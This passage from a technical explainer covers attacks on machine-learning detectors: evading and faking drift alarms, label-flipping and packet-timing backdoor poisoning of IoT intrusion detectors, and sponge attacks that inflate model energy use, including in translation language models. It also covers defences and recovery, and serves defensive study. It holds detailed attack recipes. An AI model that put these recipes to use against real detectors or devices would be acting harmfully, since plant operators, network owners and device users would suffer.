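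Comparing new readings with everything since the start gives an attacker the least opportunity, because the change has to happen before the initial period ends. The other two schemes also have some protection in practice, because the theoretical attack needs the pattern to be present already when the comparison begins. If the meter has reported a steady mix of readings for months and the 50-minute blocks then start abruptly, some of the first windows will contain unequal shares of the readings and may set off an alarm. However, the proof for two sliding windows also covers swings that grow steadily for a limited time, so an attacker could begin with swings too small to notice. The attacker also has to know the window length. Hinder and colleagues caution that their constructed streams might be numerically unstable.

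Running two detectors with different window lengths catches much of what a single detector misses, because a stream then has to evade both. In the example, the share of high readings in a 73-reading window ranges from 32% to 68%, which a second detector using that window should easily detect. This attack also fails against detectors that search for any change within a single window. Detectors that update only once per block of readings are more vulnerable, because an attacker can reorder the readings within a block freely.

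A detector that tests each sensor separately misses a change in the relation between sensors, whichever windows it uses. For example, if flow normally rises when pressure falls, an attacker can forge flow readings that stay within their usual range but no longer respond to pressure.

Operators can use the same theory to choose what an alarm should ignore. Hinder and colleagues looked for a leak in pressure readings from a water network, where demand follows daily and weekly cycles. With one-day windows, the detector mostly found weekends. With one-week windows, it mainly found the leak, but it separated the leak from the weekly cycle less well with windows of six and a half days. A detector with one-week windows would presumably also miss someone who tapped the pipe every Saturday, except on the first Saturday.

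### Faked drift

An attacker may also want to trigger the alarm. Many systems respond to drift by retraining, so a false alarm can cause them to replace a good model with a bad one. In the pump example, DDM's warning starts the collection of training data. If the attacker triggers the warning and keeps sending false data until the drift alarm, the replacement model learns mostly from those data. Even if an expert recognises the data as false, the time spent labelling them is wasted.

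Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, distinguish isolated false examples from groups that form a coherent pattern. Isolated examples slow a model's adaptation to real drift. A coherent group can make the model adapt to a change that never happened, or imitate the old state so well that the model misses a real change. Filters that look for outliers catch few coherent groups, because the false examples in them resemble one another.

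Their own detector is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that compresses each example and tries to reconstruct it. The detector works as follows:

1. It calculates the average reconstruction error for each batch of 25 to 100 examples.
2. It fits a trend to these errors over recent batches.
3. It signals drift if the earlier trend no longer helps to predict the next one.

Two changes protect the network's learning. One limits how far unusual examples can alter its parameters, and the other adds a model of noise and switches off inputs that appear corrupted.

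The researchers tested the new detector against EDDM and four other detectors on twelve data streams, including seven million records of IoT botnet traffic. They mislabeled 5% to 25% of the examples, or inserted 10 to 100 false patterns of 250 examples each. The new detector ranked first on all twelve streams under both attacks, and EDDM had the worst average rank. The false patterns did much more damage than the wrong labels. With enough false patterns, the classifier paired with any of the five older detectors performed worse than random guessing.

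The ranking is more informative than the robustness scores behind it, because the published formula measures a loss but the tables treat higher scores as better. Without the two protections, the network did only slightly better than the older detectors, so the protections account for most of its advantage. The first helped more against wrong labels, and the second helped more against false patterns.

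These attacks were also fairly crude. The wrong labels were random and the patterns came from a standard generator, so neither was designed to evade this detector. The detector also needs most of its data to be genuine. If an attacker controlled every reading from a meter, it would probably treat the false readings as real drift.

### Attacking a classifier and a drift detector together

Some organisations use a drift detector to decide what people should inspect, so an attacker has to fool two models at once. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (August 2026), Yang, Lie and Papernot tested how hard that is. They used software files, which change as malware evolves, rather than sensor readings.

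In their set-up, a classifier labels each new file as malware or harmless, and a drift detector ranks the files by how unfamiliar they are. Analysts inspect the 500 most unfamiliar files, which are about 8% of the new files in one dataset and 12% in the other. An attack succeeds only if the classifier labels the malware harmless and the file stays out of the top 500. The attacker knows a tenth of the training files, uses them to build substitute models, and uses those models to compute one set of changes that can be applied to any malware file without breaking it.

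Larger changes were generally better at fooling the classifier alone. In one dataset, it labelled 77.7% of the malware harmless with the smallest limit on the changes and 100% with the largest. The researchers then added CADE, a drift detector that measures how far a file lies from the centre of its class. Very large changes could then lower the share of files that evaded both the classifier and CADE, because they moved a file past the harmless examples into a region where CADE's training data had no examples.

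Transcendent, another drift detector, treats a file as typical if it lies far from the boundary between the two classes, on the side the classifier chose. Large changes push malware deep into the harmless side, so Transcendent could accept files that CADE would flag. Transcendent was much easier to fool when it used the ordinary classifier's internal features than when it used a network trained to keep the classes apart.

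The team also tried backdoor poisoning by adding a trigger to harmless files without changing their correct labels. More poisoned files generally helped against the classifier but sometimes hurt the joint attack. CADE's network has to reconstruct each poisoned file, and space near the centre of the harmless class is limited. In one series, increasing the poisoned files from 100 to 1,000 raised the triggered malware's average distance from that centre from 1.15 to 2.33. A larger network showed no such increase on the same dataset, so operators can't rely on this effect.

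If the results carry over to sensors, a drift detector mainly limits how far an attacker can go. Similarly, false cars caused other drivers less delay when their paths had to be believable. A plant would then do better with a detector that measures distance from known normal data than with one that treats extreme readings as reliable. This is still a guess, because water and pumps obey physical laws, which allow stronger checks than software files do.

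### Telling an attack from a natural change

None of these alarms can identify an attack by itself, since a worn meter or a new pump can also set off any of them. Korycki and Krawczyk's robust detector comes closest because it filters out some false data, but it does this by judging which examples look unusual. Natural faults can also look unusual, and a careful attacker can make false data look normal.

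The shape of a change is only weak evidence of an attack. A change that repeats exactly at the length of the detector's window is suspicious, and so is a reading with no noise. But attackers choose when the change happens, which is partly why Michel and colleagues call attack detection a worst case for methods that wait for drift and then adapt. For example, an attacker could start forging readings on the day the plant installs a new pump, when staff expect readings to change.

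Checking readings against a physical balance gives better evidence. Suppose the flow meter reports 102 litres per minute while only 100 enter the tank, which has a floor area of 20 square metres. After a day, 2,880 litres are missing, and the water level should be 14 centimetres lower than the readings imply. The engineers can apply a cumulative sum to this difference instead of to the flow itself. If the plant also measures the outflow, ordinary changes in demand cancel out and a small persistent error becomes visible. An attacker would have to forge the level and flow readings consistently to hide it.

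The balance cannot distinguish forgery from a leak or a badly calibrated meter. To tell them apart, staff have to trace the reading back to its source. If the meter's own display shows 100 and the control room receives 102, the value changed on the way. Network logs and the record of configuration changes can then show whether an engineer entered a wrong scaling factor or an intruder altered the messages. If both show 102, a portable meter clamped to the pipe can show whether the flow or the meter has changed. A cumulative sum can detect a large jump in two minutes, but these checks take far longer, so staff may have to switch to a fallback before they know the cause.

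Automatic retraining should wait for the same evidence. A plant can store the readings since the alarm separately and keep the old model available until someone has explained the change. The plant loses some accuracy by waiting if the cause was a new pump, but it still has a clean model to restore if the cause was an attack.

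## Poisoned training data in IoT intrusion detectors

Many intrusion detectors on IoT networks learn from traffic as it arrives, without holding new data back until someone has explained an alarm. They read flow records, which each summarise one connection between two devices (its duration, the number of packets and the time between them), and label each record as normal or as an attack. Once the correct label is available, the detector adjusts its parameters. Anyone who can influence the records or the labels can therefore corrupt what the detector learns.

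### Why the detector keeps learning

An operator could avoid this risk by not retraining the detector, but the detector would then go out of date. In *Toward Real-World IoT Security*, Wasswa and Lynar (2025) trained a classifier on traffic from one IoT network. It was 98.46% accurate on further traffic from that network but only 59.82% accurate on traffic from another. A single network seldom changes that much at once, but it does change over the years as its owner replaces devices and attackers change their methods.

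According to *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), experts have to take new malware apart or run it in an isolated environment to label it correctly. This is expensive, so teams often label only the samples they expect to be most informative. An attacker who controls one camera can send any traffic from it, but can change labels only by accessing or fooling the labelling tool. Changing labels is easier if the system uses the detector's own answers as labels, because an attack the detector misses then becomes a training example of normal traffic.

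A neural network that trains only on new records tends to lose its ability to detect older attacks. Some detectors therefore store a sample of old records and mix it into every update. An attacker needs to corrupt this stored sample only once, because the detector trains on the false records again at each update.

### Flipped labels, noise and backdoors

In label flipping, the attacker changes the labels of training records but not the measurements. Suppose a detector uses one measurement, the number of connections a device opens per minute, and puts its boundary halfway between the averages for normal and attack examples. Its training data contain three normal devices, with 10, 20 and 30 connections, and three infected ones, with 70, 80 and 90. The averages are 20 and 80, so the boundary is 50, and the detector flags a new device that opens 60.

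The attacker now relabels the examples with 70 and 80 connections as normal. The normal average rises to 42 and the attack average to 90, which moves the boundary to 66, so the detector classifies the device with 60 connections as normal. If the attacker flips all six labels instead, the boundary stays at 50 but the sides swap, so the detector flags the quiet devices and passes the infected ones.

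Noise injection adds random errors to the measurements but leaves the labels unchanged. If each of the six counts moves by up to 8 in either direction, the errors partly cancel out in the averages, and the boundary can't move by more than 8. Noise may do more damage to more flexible models.

A backdoor in a network detector can use packet timing as its trigger, as a backdoor in face recognition used sunglasses. The attacker adds attack records with an unusual fixed interval between packets to the training data and labels them normal. Timing is a convenient trigger because attackers control when they send packets.

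Label flipping is much easier to notice than a backdoor. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin, Haris and colleagues, 2026) reports both attacks on the stored training sample of a detector that keeps learning. Flipping every label in the sample cut accuracy from 99.95% to about 0.5%, which any operator would notice. With a backdoor, accuracy stayed above 97%, but the detector missed 95% to 100% of the attacks that carried the trigger. These miss rates come from six of nine measurements. The other three were above 100%, which is impossible, because the estimation method failed when the researchers added few records or attacked the same class twice.

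Backdoors also need very little poisoned data. Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, poisoned 0.001% of a detector's training records, and 28% of password-guessing attacks that carried the trigger then passed as normal. The share rose to 79% when they poisoned 0.002% of the records, and to 100% at 0.005%, or one record in 20,000. Accuracy on clean traffic hardly changed.

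### Five classifiers with flipped labels

Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, tested label flipping and noise injection on IoTID20, a public dataset of IoT traffic. AutoML is software that prepares data and chooses a model with little human help. They used five classifiers that update with each record: the Hoeffding Tree (a decision tree that grows as data arrive), an adaptive version of it, and three ensembles, which combine many models. They also trained a second version of each classifier with adversarial training, adding a copy of each training batch, altered by the same attack.

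The table shows their results with 0%, 40% and 100% of the training labels flipped. The alarms come from EDDM, the drift detector that measures the distance between errors.

| Classifier | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training | EDDM alarms, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding Tree | 94.2%, 94.2%, 5.8% | 5.8%, 5.8%, 5.8% | 13, 13, 10 |
| Hoeffding Adaptive Tree | 94.2%, 94.2%, 5.8% | 94.2%, 5.8%, 70.3% | 13, 13, 10 |
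| Adaptive Random Forest | 94.2%, 83.9%, 5.8% | 12.3%, 7.6%, 5.8% | 13, 3, 10 |
| Streaming Random Patches | 93.6%, 28.6%, 5.5% | 11.2%, 15.3%, 90.6% | 2, 5, 7 |
| Leveraging Bagging | 89.8%, 19.1%, 5.8% | 42.9%, 29.6%, 54.3% | 0, 15, 10 |

The two trees had probably learned almost nothing from the clean data, which would explain why 40% false labels seem to do them little harm. If 94.2% of the records belong to one class, a classifier that gives every record that label is 94.2% accurate. Its precision, weighted by class size, is 0.942² = 0.887, and its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of each class it finds, is 0.914. On clean data, both trees have a published precision of 0.888 and an F1 score of 0.914. After 40% of the labels are flipped at random, the common label still makes up about 59% of the training data, so the trees still assign it. When all the labels are false,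 they assign the rare label and are 5.8% accurate.

The Leveraging Bagging result is better evidence of harm because the model did distinguish between the classes on clean data. Its accuracy fell from 89.8% to 19.1% with 40% of the labels flipped.

With adversarial training, Streaming Random Patches scored 90.6% when every label was false but only 11.2% when every label was true. Nwokoye and colleagues call it the most robust configuration against label flipping, but it would have ruined the detector on a network that was not under attack. The extra training copies, whose labels are flipped, probably explain both scores. On clean data, each copy's false label contradicts the original. When the original label is already false, flipping it restores the true one.

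The defence made more sense against noise, where the extra copies keep their correct labels. With 40% of the records noisy, it raised Leveraging Bagging's accuracy from 60.7% to 90.4%. But noise did not always lower accuracy. Without any defence, the same classifier scored 94.2% when all its training records were noisy, compared with 89.4% in the clean run of that series.

### Why total corruption can raise fewer alarms

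With Leveraging Bagging, EDDM raised no alarms on clean data, 15 when 40% of the labels were flipped, and 10 when all of them were flipped. EDDM responds when errors come closer together than before, so it reacts little to a classifier that is consistently wrong. Similarly, in the invented example, the boundary stayed at 50 when all six labels were flipped. Flipping only some of the labels makes them contradict each other, so the classifier's rule can shift back and forth and produce errors in bursts.

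The paper does not explain the difference, but its tables support this reading. EDDM raised 10 alarms whenever the scores matched those of a classifier that gives every record the rare label, regardless of which classifier was being tested. When the scores matched those of one that always gives the common label, it raised 13, even on clean data. These alarms must therefore reflect the order in which the two classes appeared in the stream. A cluster of rare records changes the spacing of the errors, and EDDM reacts when the spacing changes again.

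The exact alarm counts are weak evidence, because Streaming Random Patches raised 2 alarms on clean data in the label-flipping series and 13 in the noise series, although the two settings should be identical. Nwokoye and colleagues leave repeated runs and significance tests for future work. They also found that no alarm in the label-flipping runs coincided with a flipped record. When every training label was flipped, any alarm on a training record would have coincided with a flipped record, so the alarms presumably fell on other records, and the lack of overlap is weak evidence about EDDM. In any case, an operator can't use the number of alarms to judge how much of the data is false.

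### Evasion leaves the training data alone

A companion paper, *Evasion Attacks on Cost-Utility-Based Adversarial Training for Online AutoML in IoT Networks* (Nwokoye, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026), used the same data and the same five classifiers but altered only the inputs to models that were already trained. The adversarially trained versions lost 0.8 to 5.3 percentage points of accuracy, starting from about 99%.

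These small losses probably understate the danger. The simulated attacker changed one measurement at a time and kept a change only if it alone produced a wrong answer, so it never found changes that cause errors only in combination. Letting it change more than a tenth of the measurements therefore made no difference. The test records had also been used to train the models.

### Poisoning small devices at the edge

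Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang flipped labels at random. A skilled attacker would choose the records that do the most damage, which is harder on a small edge device because it stores few records and overwrites them after training. *Online data poisoning attack against edge AI paradigm for IoT-enabled smart city* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack designed for these conditions. The attack selects the records with the strongest influence on the model's parameters as they arrive, then alters them to make the model's error as large as possible. The attacker needs partial knowledge of the model. In tests on edge devices with a simulated data stream, the attack did more damage than earlier methods and required less computation, so random flipping is a mild test of an online detector.

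### Federated learning and FLAME

A city may have detectors at many sites whose owners don't want to share their network traffic. With federated learning, each site trains a copy of the model on its own traffic and sends only the changes in the parameters, called an update, to a central server. The server averages the updates and sends the new model back to every site, so poisoned data at one site can affect the detectors at all the others.

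Suppose seven honest sites each propose raising a parameter by 1, and an eighth, controlled by an attacker, proposes lowering it by 20. The average change is about −1.6, so the parameter moves the wrong way. If the server uses the median instead, the parameter rises by 1. Robust rules such as the median need to compare individual updates, but some systems encrypt or mask these to protect the sites' privacy. *PVBRF-ID* (2026), a study of detectors for oilfield networks, points out that this also hides the evidence a robust rule needs. A robust rule may also exclude an honest site just because its traffic is unusual.

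*FLAME* (Mavromatis, De Feo and Khan, 2024) describes a federated system for a smart city that retrains when it detects drift. The test used one central server, 8 edge devices that trained the model and 32 small endpoints that used it. Each endpoint compares the model's confidence on current data with its confidence on the trainer's validation data, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For example, if 10% of the validation answers had a confidence below 0.8 and 55% of the current ones do, the gap at that point is 0.45.

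FLAME raises an alarm when the statistic exceeds its recent mean by three standard deviations. With a mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.04, the threshold is 0.20, so a statistic of 0.45 would trigger the alarm. The endpoint then sends its latest data to an edge device for retraining. Half of the new training set comes from the newest data and the rest from earlier periods, so that the model doesn't forget them.

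In a test on 80 months of Android apps, FLAME detected malware about as well as a system that retrained every month, with almost 66% less data traffic. Mavromatis and colleagues name poisoning as one cause of drift, but they tested only natural changes in malware. Their design calls for checking endpoint data before training, but the paper describes no test for poisoned data. If an attacker caused the drift, FLAME's normal response would put the attacker's data into half of the next training set. A backdoor might not trigger an alarm, and an attacker who changed the data gradually could raise the alarm threshold, because it follows recent values as the flow meter's moving baseline does.

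### Checking data before the detector learns from them

The first check is provenance, a record of where each piece of data came from and who has changed it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) recommends tracking provenance and using digital signatures to authenticate trusted revisions of data. A signature can expose later tampering with a label, but it doesn't prove that the data were true, as is also the case with messages from connected cars.

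Outlier tests, which flag records unlike the rest, can catch extreme values, but an infected device that imitates normal traffic is much harder to find. *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) rates the difficulty of detection as high for such imitation and low to moderate for flipped labels. According to *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025), most such tests assume that only a small share of the data is false. An attacker can break this assumption by poisoning an entire small batch, such as all the examples of a newly installed type of sensor.

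Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, offer a test with a mathematical guarantee. It compares a model trained on known clean data with one trained on the suspect data. For a record $x$ and each possible label $y$, each model gives a p-value, which is low if the label fits the record badly compared with known examples. The test then calculates

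$$p_\cap(x)=\max_y\,\min\big(p_{\text{clean}}(x,y),\;p_{\text{suspect}}(x,y)\big).$$

For each label, the test takes the smaller of the probabilities given by the clean model and the suspect model, then keeps the largest of these values. If it is below a limit such as 0.05, no label is plausible under both models, and the test flags the record. For example, if a record contains a trigger, the clean model might give it 0.60 for "attack" and 0.02 for "normal", while the suspect model gives it 0.03 and 0.70. The smaller values are 0.03 for "attack" and 0.02 for "normal". The larger of these is 0.03, which is below the limit, so the test flags the record. For an ordinary attack record, both models might give "attack" at least 0.50, so the record passes.

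The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The operator needs some labelled data that are certainly clean, and the order of those data must not matter. The proof excludes time series, so it doesn't fit network traffic that changes from month to month. It also covers only "effective" trigger attacks, meaning those where the clean model gives the attacker's label a p-value below the limit and the suspect model accepts no other label. This definition assumes the same disagreement that the test is designed to detect.

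Esfandiari and colleagues evaluated the test on images. With 0.1% of the training images poisoned and a limit of 0.05, it missed 2.4% of triggered images of everyday objects and 2.3% of triggered images of German traffic signs, with false alarm rates of 0.8% and 0%. When only 0.002% of the everyday-object training images were poisoned, the trigger still worked 69% of the time, but the test missed 48% of triggered images. Spelter and colleagues' network backdoors worked at similarly low poisoning rates, so the test may perform worst at the rates that matter most for intrusion detectors.

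Operators can also compare successive batches of training data. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) proves that a detector which verifies data from task to task can still converge on a good model if the number of attacked tasks grows more slowly than the total number of tasks. The proof does not cover an attacker who poisons a fixed share of the batches indefinitely.

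### Testing the detector after an update

After each update, staff can test the detector on a trusted set of records that they have kept out of training and whose labels they have checked by hand. This check would immediately catch the label flipping in Ariffin and colleagues' test but could easily miss the backdoor. The average F1 score over the classes, which gives rare attacks as much weight as common ones, is more sensitive than accuracy. In the backdoor test with the smallest stored sample, the average F1 score fell from 0.996 to 0.968, while accuracy fell by 0.03 percentage points. Staff could still mistake that drop in F1 for ordinary variation.

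Running an earlier version of the detector on the same new traffic gives operators specific records to investigate. If the earlier version flags 500 records that the new one passes, the new one may have corrected false alarms, but a backdoor is a more likely explanation if all 500 have the same interval between packets. This comparison works only after the attacker has used the trigger.

Spelter and colleagues search for the trigger in advance. Their method changes one measurement at a time in many attack records and finds the smallest change that makes most of them pass as normal. It does the same with a baseline model trained on a small trusted set, then ranks the measurements by how much the two models' results differ. The baseline is necessary because clean detectors are also sensitive to some measurements. One poisoned measurement ranked 21st without the baseline and first with it. Another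 ranked second, behind a harmless measurement, so the method gives staff a short list to check. A trigger spread over several measurements may leave a weaker signal in each.

### Stopping, restoring and retraining

Once staff suspect poisoning, they should stop the detector from learning, because each update may add more false data or push useful evidence out of a small memory. The detector can keep working without updates, but it will gradually go out of date. Wasswa and Lynar's design could make a longer pause tolerable. It leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a small separate model to convert new traffic to resemble the old, which raised accuracy on the second network from 59.82% to 96.56%. This training appears to use no labels, so flipped labels should not affect it, but forged traffic might.

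Next, the operator restores a known good version, so it needs to have kept several. If records with the trigger are available, staff can find the last clean version by testing the middle one, then repeating the process on the half that contains the change. With 52 weekly versions, this takes at most six tests, assuming that every version after the first poisoned one still has the backdoor. If staff have only ordinary test records, a poisoned version may look as good as a clean one, so it is safer to restore a version from before the attacker could have had access.

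Operators have to remove any false records from the stored sample as well as restore the model, because otherwise the next update would poison it again. In a federated system, the server also has to replace the model on every device and exclude the compromised site until its owner has cleaned it. Provenance records can show which other data came from the same source. Once staff know the trigger, it can help them find the matching training records, although some legitimate records may also match.

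Staff can then retrain from scratch or from the restored version. Continuing from the poisoned version is riskier, because its parameters may retain the backdoor even after the data are clean. If the original data are no longer available, staff can switch off the parts of the network that respond most to the trigger and train the rest briefly on clean records. Spelter and colleagues tried this on three detectors whose backdoors had worked every time. The backdoor's success rate fell to 1% in two of them but was still 26% in the third. The operator should therefore test the repaired detector with the trigger as well as with ordinary traffic before turning learning back on.

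## Sponge attacks on battery-powered devices: how they are classed and measured

A sponge attack makes a model do more work per input, which increases the energy used for each answer and drains a device's battery early. A fitness band or a vibration sensor on a pump can fail this way while still giving correct answers, so the attack can escape the tests that expose a poisoned intrusion detector, which compare its answers with correct ones. An ordinary denial-of-service attack overwhelms a service with too many requests or very large ones. Operators can limit the number and size of requests, but these limits do little against a sponge attack because its inputs can be normal in number and size.

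### Why some inputs cost more than others

A neural network passes each input through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its parameters and adds the products. Many networks replace negative sums with zero before passing them to the next layer. These zeros add nothing to the next layer's sums, so some chips detect them and skip the multiplications. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier finding that 44% of a network's operations involve a zero on average. A chip that skipped them used half as much energy.

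If 1,000 neurons each feed 100 neurons in the next layer, that step takes 100,000 multiplications. If 400 of the 1,000 outputs are zero, a chip that skips multiplications by zero performs only 60,000. With an input that leaves 50 zeros, it performs 95,000, or 58% more, and the network may still give the same answer. The share of zeros is called activation sparsity.

Early-exit networks save energy by stopping partway through if their confidence is high enough. A twelve-layer network that checks its confidence after every fourth layer might recognise a clear picture of a bus after four layers. If an attacker alters the picture so that the confidence stays just below the threshold, the network runs all twelve layers, which takes three times as much computation.

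Models that translate, transcribe or write run once for each token (a word or part of a word) until they produce an end marker. An input that delays the end marker therefore makes the model run more times and use more energy, up to the maximum length the developer has set.

### Bottleneck and channel

An attacker can cause the same waste in several ways, so *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a September 2026 survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues, classifies every attack by both its bottleneck and its delivery channel. The bottleneck is the part of the computation that the attack makes more demanding, and the delivery channel is the route the attacker uses to do this. The survey lists seven channels, including altered inputs, objects in front of a sensor, documents that a model reads, training data and tampered parameters. The table shows three of the channels for the bottlenecks described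 above. The survey also covers other bottlenecks, such as the steps that filter and track objects in video.

| Bottleneck | Through the input | Through training | Through the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation sparsity | Sponge examples | Sponge poisoning | Small changes to a finished model |
| Early exits | Images that keep confidence low | Training that prevents early exits | None listed |
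| Output length | One changed character in a sentence to translate | A trigger after which the model never stops writing | One to four flipped bits in memory |

Earlier schemes used one of these dimensions or neither. NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by stage, so it separates sponge examples from sponge poisoning even though both waste energy in the same multiplications. Gu and colleagues describe two closer predecessors. A 2025 review by Rathnasuriya and colleagues sorts attacks by whether they increase the work per run, the number of runs or the number of outputs passed to later steps. These categories resemble the bottleneck dimension but leave out the channel. A 2026 survey by Brachemi Meftah and colleagues sorts attacks by the established categories for adversarial attacks and by the application under attack.

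Classifying an attack by both channel and bottleneck helps an operator investigate and contain it. The channel determines where the operator can find evidence of the attack and how long its effect lasts. The operator can inspect an altered input, and the waste ends when the attacker withdraws it, whereas a poisoned model wastes energy even on normal inputs. The bottleneck determines which limit will work. For example, a maximum output length stops a translation model whether a strange sentence or a flipped bit has suppressed its end marker.

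The categories overlap. Poisoning an early-exit network can prevent early exits and make each layer use more energy. The original sponge examples for language models both lengthened the computation and reduced the number of zeros.

### The amplification factor

The amplification factor is the cost under attack divided by the cost of comparable normal inputs. Gu and colleagues define it as

$$AF_M(x^{\text{adv}})=\frac{M(x^{\text{adv}})}{\operatorname{median}_{x_0\in\mathcal{B}(x^{\text{adv}})} M(x_0)}.$$

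Here $x^{\text{adv}}$ is the attacker's input, $M$ is the chosen measure of resource use, and $\mathcal{B}(x^{\text{adv}})$ is a set of matched normal inputs, which resemble the attacker's input in task and length and run on the same model and hardware with the same settings and load. If the attacker started from a particular normal input, the value of $M$ for that input replaces the median.

For example, a translation device might produce a median of 12 tokens for normal ten-word sentences. If an altered ten-word sentence makes it produce 240 tokens, the factor is 20. A tester who compared that sentence with normal texts that also produce 240 tokens would get a factor of 1 and miss the attack. Testers must therefore never select normal inputs by the quantity under attack, which here is the number of output tokens.

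Reports also need to specify whether a factor refers to operations, time or energy, because the same attack can produce a different factor for each. Suppose a chip takes 10 milliseconds per input, with 8 spent fetching data from memory and 2 on multiplications. At 50 milliwatts (mW), it uses 0.5 millijoules. An attack that doubles the number of multiplications adds only 2 milliseconds, for a total of 12. If the busier chip draws 55 mW, it uses 0.66 millijoules. The attack therefore has a factor of 2 in operations, 1.2 in time and 1.32 in energy.

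Very small denominators also cause problems, because when a meter reads almost zero for the normal input, a slight error in that reading can turn a trivial difference into a large ratio. Gu and colleagues want such studies to state the denominator, and to report the absolute change when the denominator is zero. In their survey, they kept each study's own measure because converting the results to a common one would have been misleading.

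### Sponge examples

In 2021, Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge examples, which are inputs designed to make a model use as much energy or time as possible. Against language models, they often increased both by a factor of about 30. One such input increased a commercial translation service's response time from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. According to Gu and colleagues, the original paper attributes most of the effect to the number of tokens the models had to process and produce.

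The effect was much smaller against image classifiers. A later study could not reproduce the original results and found that energy use rose by at most about 3% in the classifiers it tested. The small increase is plausible because an ordinary image classifier performs nearly the same calculations for every picture, and only the share of zeros varies. Another follow-up found that plain, uniform images already act as sponge examples, so an attacker may gain little from computing a special one.

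Anyone assessing a battery-powered device should therefore first check whether its model produces outputs of variable length. Changing a single character or token in a sentence raised the processing time of three public translation systems by between 85% and 3,153%, and translating such sentences on a mobile device used more than 30 times as much battery charge as translating normal ones. This was possible because developers had set high limits on output length. Of 1,455 public translation models, 1,370 allowed outputs of 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a typical sentence needs. Small changes to recorded speech have slowed speech recognition by a factor of up to 40 in the same way.

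### Attacks on early exits

ILFO, the first attack on networks that adapt their own workload, made them perform up to 100% of the calculations they normally skip. The best-documented attack on connected devices is DeepSloth. It targeted an early-exit network split between a small device, which handled the easy images, and a cloud server, which handled the rest. Altered images sent 96% of one test set and 99.97% of another to the cloud. The average delay rose from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds on the first set and from 7.4 to about 11 on the second.

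By the definition above, these are factors of about 22 and 1.5, although the final delay is the same. DeepSloth's headline range of 1.5 to 5 is instead the ratio of the added delay to the roughly 2 milliseconds the attacker spent on each image. The attack also lowered accuracy by 75% to 99% when the attacker knew the model, so victims would probably notice wrong answers before a drained battery.

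When uncertain images go to a shared server, an attack can slow other users' requests. In GateDrain, small changes to images raised the share sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9% without adding any requests. The 99th-percentile delay for other users' requests grew by a factor of 2.3 to 12.8, depending on how the requests arrived. A battery-powered device would also use radio energy for every image it sent.

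### Training a model to waste energy

Computing a sponge example for every input takes effort, and the attacker has to keep submitting them. Cinà and colleagues moved the attack to training. Their attacker is a company that trains models for others, or a participant in federated learning, and needs to control only a few of the training updates. The attack leaves the images and labels correct, unlike poisoning that makes detectors give wrong answers, so checking the data does not reveal it.

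Normal training looks for parameters $w$ that minimise the error $L$ over the training set $D$. Sponge poisoning also rewards activity on a small subset $P$:

$$\min_w \sum_{(x,y)\in D} L(x,y,w)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{(x,y)\in P}E(x,w),\qquad E(x,w)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{a_i^2}{a_i^2+\sigma}.$$

The setting $\lambda$ controls how much the attacker values waste compared with accuracy. $E$ is an approximate count of active neurons. Here $a_i$ is the output of neuron $i$ for the input $x$, and $n$ is the total number of neurons across all layers. With $\sigma=0.0001$, an output of 0 adds nothing to the count, 0.001 adds 0.01, and 0.1 adds 0.99.

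Training works by small steps along a slope, so it can't use an exact count, which jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a neuron becomes active. The fraction provides the slope. If $\sigma$ is too small, the jump returns, and if it is too large, the count becomes inaccurate. The 2021 attack used the size of the outputs instead of their number. When Cinà and colleagues tried that in training, it mostly raised the outputs of active neurons without activating the others. Energy use hardly rose, and one face classifier's accuracy fell from 77% to 19%.

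They tested the new objective in a simulator of a zero-skipping chip. The energy ratio is the energy a model uses with skipping divided by the energy it would use without it, so a ratio of 1 means skipping saves nothing. The energy increase is an amplification factor that compares the poisoned model with a clean one. The table shows results with 15% of the training updates poisoned.

| Images | Energy ratio, clean | Energy ratio, poisoned | Energy increase | Accuracy, clean and poisoned |
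|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.627 | 0.984 | 1.568 | 77.1%, 79.7% |
| German traffic signs | 0.708 | 0.956 | 1.349 | 93.3%, 93.2% |
| Everyday objects | 0.749 | 0.922 | 1.231 | 92.3%, 90.9% |

The increase of 1.568 was the largest reported and close to the maximum possible. The ratio can't exceed 1, so the increase can't exceed 1 divided by the clean ratio, or 1.59 for the face model. Losing zeros can therefore do much harm only to a model that was very sparse to begin with.

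Accuracy barely fell and in one case rose, so a buyer who tested only accuracy would accept the model. A buyer could also set an energy limit, but the attacker can lower $\lambda$ to stay under it. Clean models in the tests had ratios from 0.63 to 0.77, so the buyer would not know which ratio to expect.

Changing the parameters of a trained model is easier but achieves less. SkipSponge, which alters a model's biases (the constants its neurons add to their sums), raised energy use by 1.4% to 13.1% with access to less than 1% of the training data.

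### Phones and wearables

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested the attack on real phones in *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning*. Each phone classified images continuously in flight mode with the screen dimmed. On a phone with a Snapdragon 8 Gen 1, then a recent chip, the clean model used 16% of the battery and poisoned versions used 17% to 21%, depending on $\lambda$. On an older Snapdragon 845, which has less specialised hardware for AI, the clean model used 16% and poisoned versions used 18% to 19%, with no clear trend as $\lambda$ rose. The researchers concluded that newer chips may be more vulnerable because they have more energy savings to lose.

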